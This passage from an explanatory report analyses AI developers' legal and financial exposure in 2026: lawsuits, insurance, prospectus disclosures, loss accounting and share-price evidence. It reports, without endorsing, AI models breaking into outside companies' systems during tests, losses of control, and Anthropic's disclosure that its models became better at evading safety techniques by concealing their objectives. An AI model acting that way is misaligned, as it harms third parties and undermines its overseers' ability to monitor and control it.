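Models from other companies also entered outside systems in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had confirmed a similar event. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

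No state appears to have sued Anthropic, Google or Meta over these incidents by early December 2026, but private groups have. On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued all three companies along with OpenAI and SpaceX, which also develops AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models. This demand is much broader than California's. Like the October demands on self-improving models, it concerns the amount of development as well as the care companies take.

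The nonprofits also rely heavily on what the companies have said. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and cites similar warnings from the heads of OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX. These forecasts show that the executives recognised a risk, but not that any company took too little care. An executive who took the danger seriously would have more reason to make such a forecast than one who ignored it.

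Since 2004, private plaintiffs such as the nonprofits have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California does not have to show such a loss. A judge could dismiss the nonprofits' suit for failing to show one, without considering whether the five companies were careful.

States may have chosen OpenAI for reasons that have little to do with how careful it is compared with its rivals. Its incident was among the first to become public and involved hundreds of agents. Florida was already suing it over ChatGPT, and the October states could add claims about agents to complaints that were mostly about consumers. Counting state suits is therefore a poor way to rank developers by safety. OpenAI's objection that the states singled it out is fair, but it would not excuse the company if its tests were reckless.

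In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. No state had sued Anthropic, which suggests that incidents alone can lead a developer to restrict its tests. The comparison with OpenAI's pauses is imperfect, however, because Anthropic had seen what happened to OpenAI and could expect similar letters.

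### What each ending would reveal

No court has yet decided any of the state cases against OpenAI. The table gives the most likely ways for California's case to end.

| Ending | What it would reveal about OpenAI's conduct |
|---|---|
| The judge dismisses the case | Almost nothing, since the ruling would assume that the alleged facts were true |
| OpenAI pays and changes nothing | Little, unless outsiders can estimate the penalties it avoided |
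| OpenAI accepts a consent judgment that limits its tests | Which limits it could accept, and later, if someone audits it, whether it kept to them |
| The state wins at trial | What OpenAI knew, how it monitored its tests and whether its public statements were true |
| OpenAI wins at trial | That the state's evidence fell short on the claims it brought |

A trial would be the most informative ending, whichever side won, because both sides would have to present test records and question the people who ran the tests. A ruling that OpenAI had misled the public would still leave open whether the tests were dangerous. A ruling that the tests were a public nuisance would come much closer to a finding that OpenAI took too little care.

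The judge might also order changes while the case continues. Judges ordinarily decide whether to do this by estimating how likely the state is to win and comparing the harm of acting with the harm of waiting. Such an order would be some evidence that the state's case was strong, but the judge would issue it before seeing most of the documents.

Meta's settlement makes a consent judgment a realistic possibility for OpenAI. But OpenAI also faces at least nine other states and dozens of private plaintiffs, so it might pay California a large sum to avoid findings that the others could use against it. If it expected every other state to demand the same terms, it might also refuse a deal that careful lawyers would otherwise recommend. Meta dealt with that problem by settling with almost all the states at once.

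The conduct terms would be more informative than the money if they required more than OpenAI already does. A promise to train frontier models without live internet access would repeat a rule the company published in November, though a court order would stop it from dropping the rule if a rival pulled ahead. OpenAI would find it harder to accept an outside auditor with access to its test records, or a duty to report every loss of control. Either would also show outsiders how many tests were run and how severe each incident was, which they need to know to judge whether 80 losses of control is a bad record.

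## What insurers, investors and company accounts show about exposure

Insurers and companies have more reason than commentators to describe a developer's legal exposure accurately. An insurer loses money if it misjudges that exposure, and investors can sue a company that misstates it. Their figures and warnings are therefore useful evidence, although they concern what a developer may have to pay, not how carefully it behaves.

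### How insurance can reward or weaken care

Liability insurance pays claims against a company in return for a premium. An uninsured developer might face an 8 per cent chance each year of a $100 million claim, and be able to halve that chance by spending $2 million a year on safeguards. It would buy the safeguards, because they would save it an average of $4 million a year in claims. With full cover at a fixed premium, the insurer would get that saving and the developer would have no financial reason to spend the $2 million, a problem economists call moral hazard.

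An insurer can restore the developer's incentive to buy safeguards by inspecting them and cutting the premium from $8 million to $4 million. It can also refuse to cover a developer without them, or set a deductible, the first part of any claim, which the customer pays itself. With a $40 million deductible, the safeguards would save the developer only $1.6 million a year, less than they cost. Raising the deductible to $60 million would increase the saving to $2.4 million, enough to make them worth buying. Trout adds that some insurers pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

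Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' efforts reduce harm more than moral hazard increases it. Scholars disagree about how often that happens. Critics have documented that some insurers underpriced risks to win customers, and that others encouraged customers to avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information.

### Rare, new and correlated losses

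An insurer can reward a precaution only if it knows roughly how much the precaution reduces the risk. Car insurers can learn this from millions of crashes, but rare disasters provide very little data. If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent, a decade will pass without one about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent if the yearly chance is 3 per cent. An insurer would therefore learn little from a quiet decade about which chance was correct, though the premium should be three times as high in the second case.

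New technology makes past claims less useful too. In Tufts Now, Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, compares insuring AI with cyber insurance. Cyber insurers also lacked reliable records, and judging a customer's defences could require intrusive access to its systems. As incidents accumulated, cover became easier to buy and insurers gave better safety advice. Wolff expects AI to be harder to insure because it is more complex and changes faster.

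Correlated losses are a problem even when the insurer knows the average risk. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will very rarely see more than 20, so $200 million is nearly always enough. If all the businesses use the same AI model and one flaw would harm them all, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but in one year in a hundred the insurer must pay $10 billion.

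### Exclusions and self-insurance

Some insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI claims. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

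These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Those businesses may respond by asking developers to cover their losses by contract. The exclusions are weak evidence that insurers consider the models dangerous, since an insurer may also refuse a small risk it can't measure. Wolff notes that many existing policies still cover AI risks, and that an exclusion can be hard to apply when nobody can prove AI played a part in, say, a cyberattack. Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but most of these are narrow, and many cover risks that older policies may already cover.

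The largest developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would have paid a fifth of Anthropic's book settlement. According to Wolff, some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, and Anthropic reportedly used some of its own funds for the settlement.

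Self-insurance avoids moral hazard, because the developer pays every claim with its own money. However, no outside insurer inspects its safety work, and the developer can pay only what it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, which would cover the $10 billion power-grid disaster in the earlier example. But the company has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, so in a crisis its suppliers might compete with victims for the same money.

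Anthropic has warned investors that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also said that insurers may lack expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

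### The case for compulsory cover

Developers that couldn't pay for a disaster have little reason to insure against one. The developer in the power-grid example had $3 billion and a 2 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Full cover would cost at least $200 million, but without it the developer expects to lose only $60 million, so it would not buy the policy voluntarily. If the law required it to buy full cover, and the insurer halved the premium for developers with the $50 million safeguards, adopting them would cut its premium by at least $100 million.

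Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm when a catastrophe would hurt people other than the company's customers. Several features of frontier AI add to that potential. Developers are racing for market share, and many founders are probably overconfident. A disaster at one company would also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power's, and that company would bear only part of the damage.

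Trout doubts that the market will produce suitable insurance unaided. He proposes a mandate limited to a few leading developers and to the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover them all. The law would bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. Otherwise, a developer could meet the mandate by moving money between its own accounts, with no outsider checking its safety work.

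The insurer would not need to price the risk exactly. In the power-grid example, the true risk is 2 per cent, but a developer would buy the safeguards as long as the insurer estimated the original risk at more than 1 per cent. If the insurer estimated it at 0.8 per cent, the discount would be only $40 million, and the developer would not buy them.

A mutual insurer with only a few members could not spread risk widely, so most of its value would come from inspecting them. Each member would have a reason to insist on inspections, since it would help pay for any other member's disaster. But members would also save money by agreeing on lenient standards, and as competitors they might hesitate to reveal their weaknesses to an insurer they jointly own. Compulsory cover would also have to be limited to what the insurer could pay, so the incentive to prevent larger disasters would be too weak.

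### What Anthropic told its investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus that describes its business and the risks of investing in it. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Nolan, about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

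The length of such a list is weak evidence of a company's conduct. Under American law, buyers of newly listed shares can sue the company over an important error or omission in the prospectus, even an innocent one, so careful and careless developers both have good reason to list every risk their lawyers can think of. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticises Anthropic for writing at great length about risks to investors and little about risks to everyone else. The law's focus on buyers helps to explain that imbalance too.

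Warnings that could drive customers away are more informative. Anthropic gave one when it told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". Mowshowitz still thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

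Companies can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue such a claim against Alphabet, which had kept a general warning about privacy failures in its reports after discovering a real one in its Google+ social network.

The threat of such suits may make companies more candid with investors than with reporters. In July 2026 Anthropic's deputy general counsel told the press that the ruling in its favour on training "remains the law today". Three months later, the company told investors that courts had not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law applies to training AI models (quoted in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). It added that it believed in good faith that its practices were fair use.

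Investors also had reason to value the book settlement, regardless of what it implied about fault. City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic* quotes analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence who thought Anthropic faced "significantly less legal uncertainty" over copyright than OpenAI. A company that plans to sell shares may pay extra to settle a claim whose cost investors can't estimate.

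The settlement did not end claims over the same downloads. In August 2026, the month after final approval, music publishers sued Anthropic over pirated books that contained lyrics and sheet music. Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint* (2026) covers at least hundreds of songs. If it covered 500, statutory damages could reach $75 million. The complaint also alleges that two founders, Dario Amodei and Ben Mann, are personally liable. Personal claims can frighten executives more than claims against their company, but companies often reimburse executives or buy them insurance.

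Shareholders will have limited power to discipline Anthropic's managers over legal losses, other than by selling their shares. A special share gives a company owned by the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can generally choose a majority of the board.

### When accounts must show a loss

American accounting rules require a company to book a loss from a lawsuit before the case ends only if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. If the company can estimate only a range, and no figure within it is more likely than the rest, it books the lowest. If a loss is reasonably possible but not probable, the company must describe it and either estimate the amount or state that it can't.

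A company may book no loss even when its expected liability is large. A developer with a 30 per cent chance of losing $2 billion has an expected liability of $600 million, but it books no loss because the loss isn't probable. Another developer with an 80 per cent chance of losing between $100 million and $2 billion might book only $100 million.

A provision, the sum a company sets aside for a probable loss, often appears only when a settlement is close. Accountants generally treat an offer to settle as evidence that a loss of at least that amount is probable. So a new provision may show that a company has decided to settle, which even a careful company may do. Companies also have a reason to disclose as little as the rules allow, because plaintiffs could use a published figure as a starting point for negotiations.

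The largest technology companies reveal little about individual cases. Microsoft usually gives one total for the money it has set aside and another for further losses that are reasonably possible. Alphabet gives amounts for its large European antitrust fines but discusses many other claims only in general terms. In October 2025 Meta warned that trials over young users might "ultimately result in a material loss", but gave no amount. Ten months later it settled with the states and expected to record an expense of about $10 billion.

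Accounts can also show a large loss when no money has left the company. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Mowshowitz explains that the loss arose because notes the company had issued to investors rose in value as the company did. Over the same six months, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

### What a share price can measure

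When a company's shares trade publicly, researchers can use an event study to estimate how much a verdict or settlement changed its value. They first use past prices to work out how the shares usually move with the market, then subtract that expected movement from the actual one:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βM*)

Here *R* is the return on the company's shares that day and *M* is the market's return. The researchers estimate *α*, the shares' usual return when the market is flat, and *β*, how strongly the shares respond to the market.

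Meta's shares rose by roughly 1 per cent on 26 August 2026, the day it settled with the states, according to The News International's *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (2026). That figure includes the effect of the wider market. If *α* is zero and *β* is 1.2, the abnormal return would be 0.04 per cent if the market rose by 0.8 per cent that day, and 1.6 per cent if the market fell by 0.5 per cent.

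Even a 1.6 per cent move would be weak evidence if Meta's shares often move that much for unrelated reasons. Akey and Appel found that shares in parent companies protected by the Superfund ruling rose by about 1 per cent. That result is more convincing because they averaged over many companies, which cancels out much of the unrelated movement.

If the settlement did raise Meta's value, the most likely reason is that investors were relieved. The states had said they would seek up to $1.4 trillion. For investors who thought there was a 1 per cent chance of Meta paying that much, the expected loss was $14 billion, more than the expense Meta expected to record. They could therefore welcome the settlement while believing that Meta had behaved badly. The News International also notes that the deal left Meta's ad-targeting business alone, so investors may have concluded that most of its profits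 were safe.

A company's share price can rise on the day it settles a lawsuit even if the lawsuit has punished the company overall. If earlier news of the investigation and trial had cut its value by 3 per cent, and the settlement restored 1 per cent, shareholders would still have lost about 2 per cent. An event study of the whole dispute would have to cover every date on which investors learned something important.

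Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when it settled with authors in 2025, so an ordinary event study of the deal is impossible. Prediction markets later gave a rough idea of how investors reacted to other news. Mowshowitz inferred from them that disappointing revenue for the third quarter of 2026 lowered the company's value by about 4 per cent. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports a $965 billion valuation from the company's latest private funding round. At that valuation, the fall would be about $39 billion, or 26 times the book settlement.

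### Payments beside revenue and computing costs

The table compares legal payments with the size of each business. Meta's settlement concerned social media, not AI models. The figure for Meta's revenue is from Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Anthropic's computing costs are from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). OpenAI's figures are from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on press reports of OpenAI's accounts.

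| Company | Legal payment | Revenue | Computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.5bn to authors and publishers (agreed 2025) | $16.3bn (first half of 2026) | $8.9bn, including infrastructure (first half of 2026) |
| OpenAI | No large payment made public | $13.1bn (2025) | Nearly $17bn paid to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier (2025) |
| Character.AI | Confidential sums to families (from January 2026) | At most $5.3m a month | $10m a month (2025) |
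| Meta | Up to $18bn to states over ten years (agreed August 2026) | $201bn (2025) | Not reported separately |

As Anthropic grew, the book settlement shrank relative to the company's revenue as well as its value. The company said its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year in August 2025. At that rate, the settlement equalled at most 110 days of revenue when Anthropic agreed to it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, and the settlement equalled about eight days of revenue.

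The Conference Board's *Judge Preliminarily Approves Settlement in Anthropic Copyright Case* (2025) mentions critics who doubted that Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment would deter further violations. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, the lawyer Tod Cohen pointed out that Anthropic had to delete only the data, not its models. Destroying a model could cost a developer much more than a payment, because it would have to buy computing to train a replacement and might lose sales in the meantime.

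Computing costs also suggest how large a liability would have to be to affect when a developer releases a model. Anthropic spent an average of about $1.5 billion a month on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, as much as the whole book settlement. If extra safety tests delayed a new model by a month and left a quarter of that capacity idle, the delay would cost about $370 million, not counting lost sales. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that delaying a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position.
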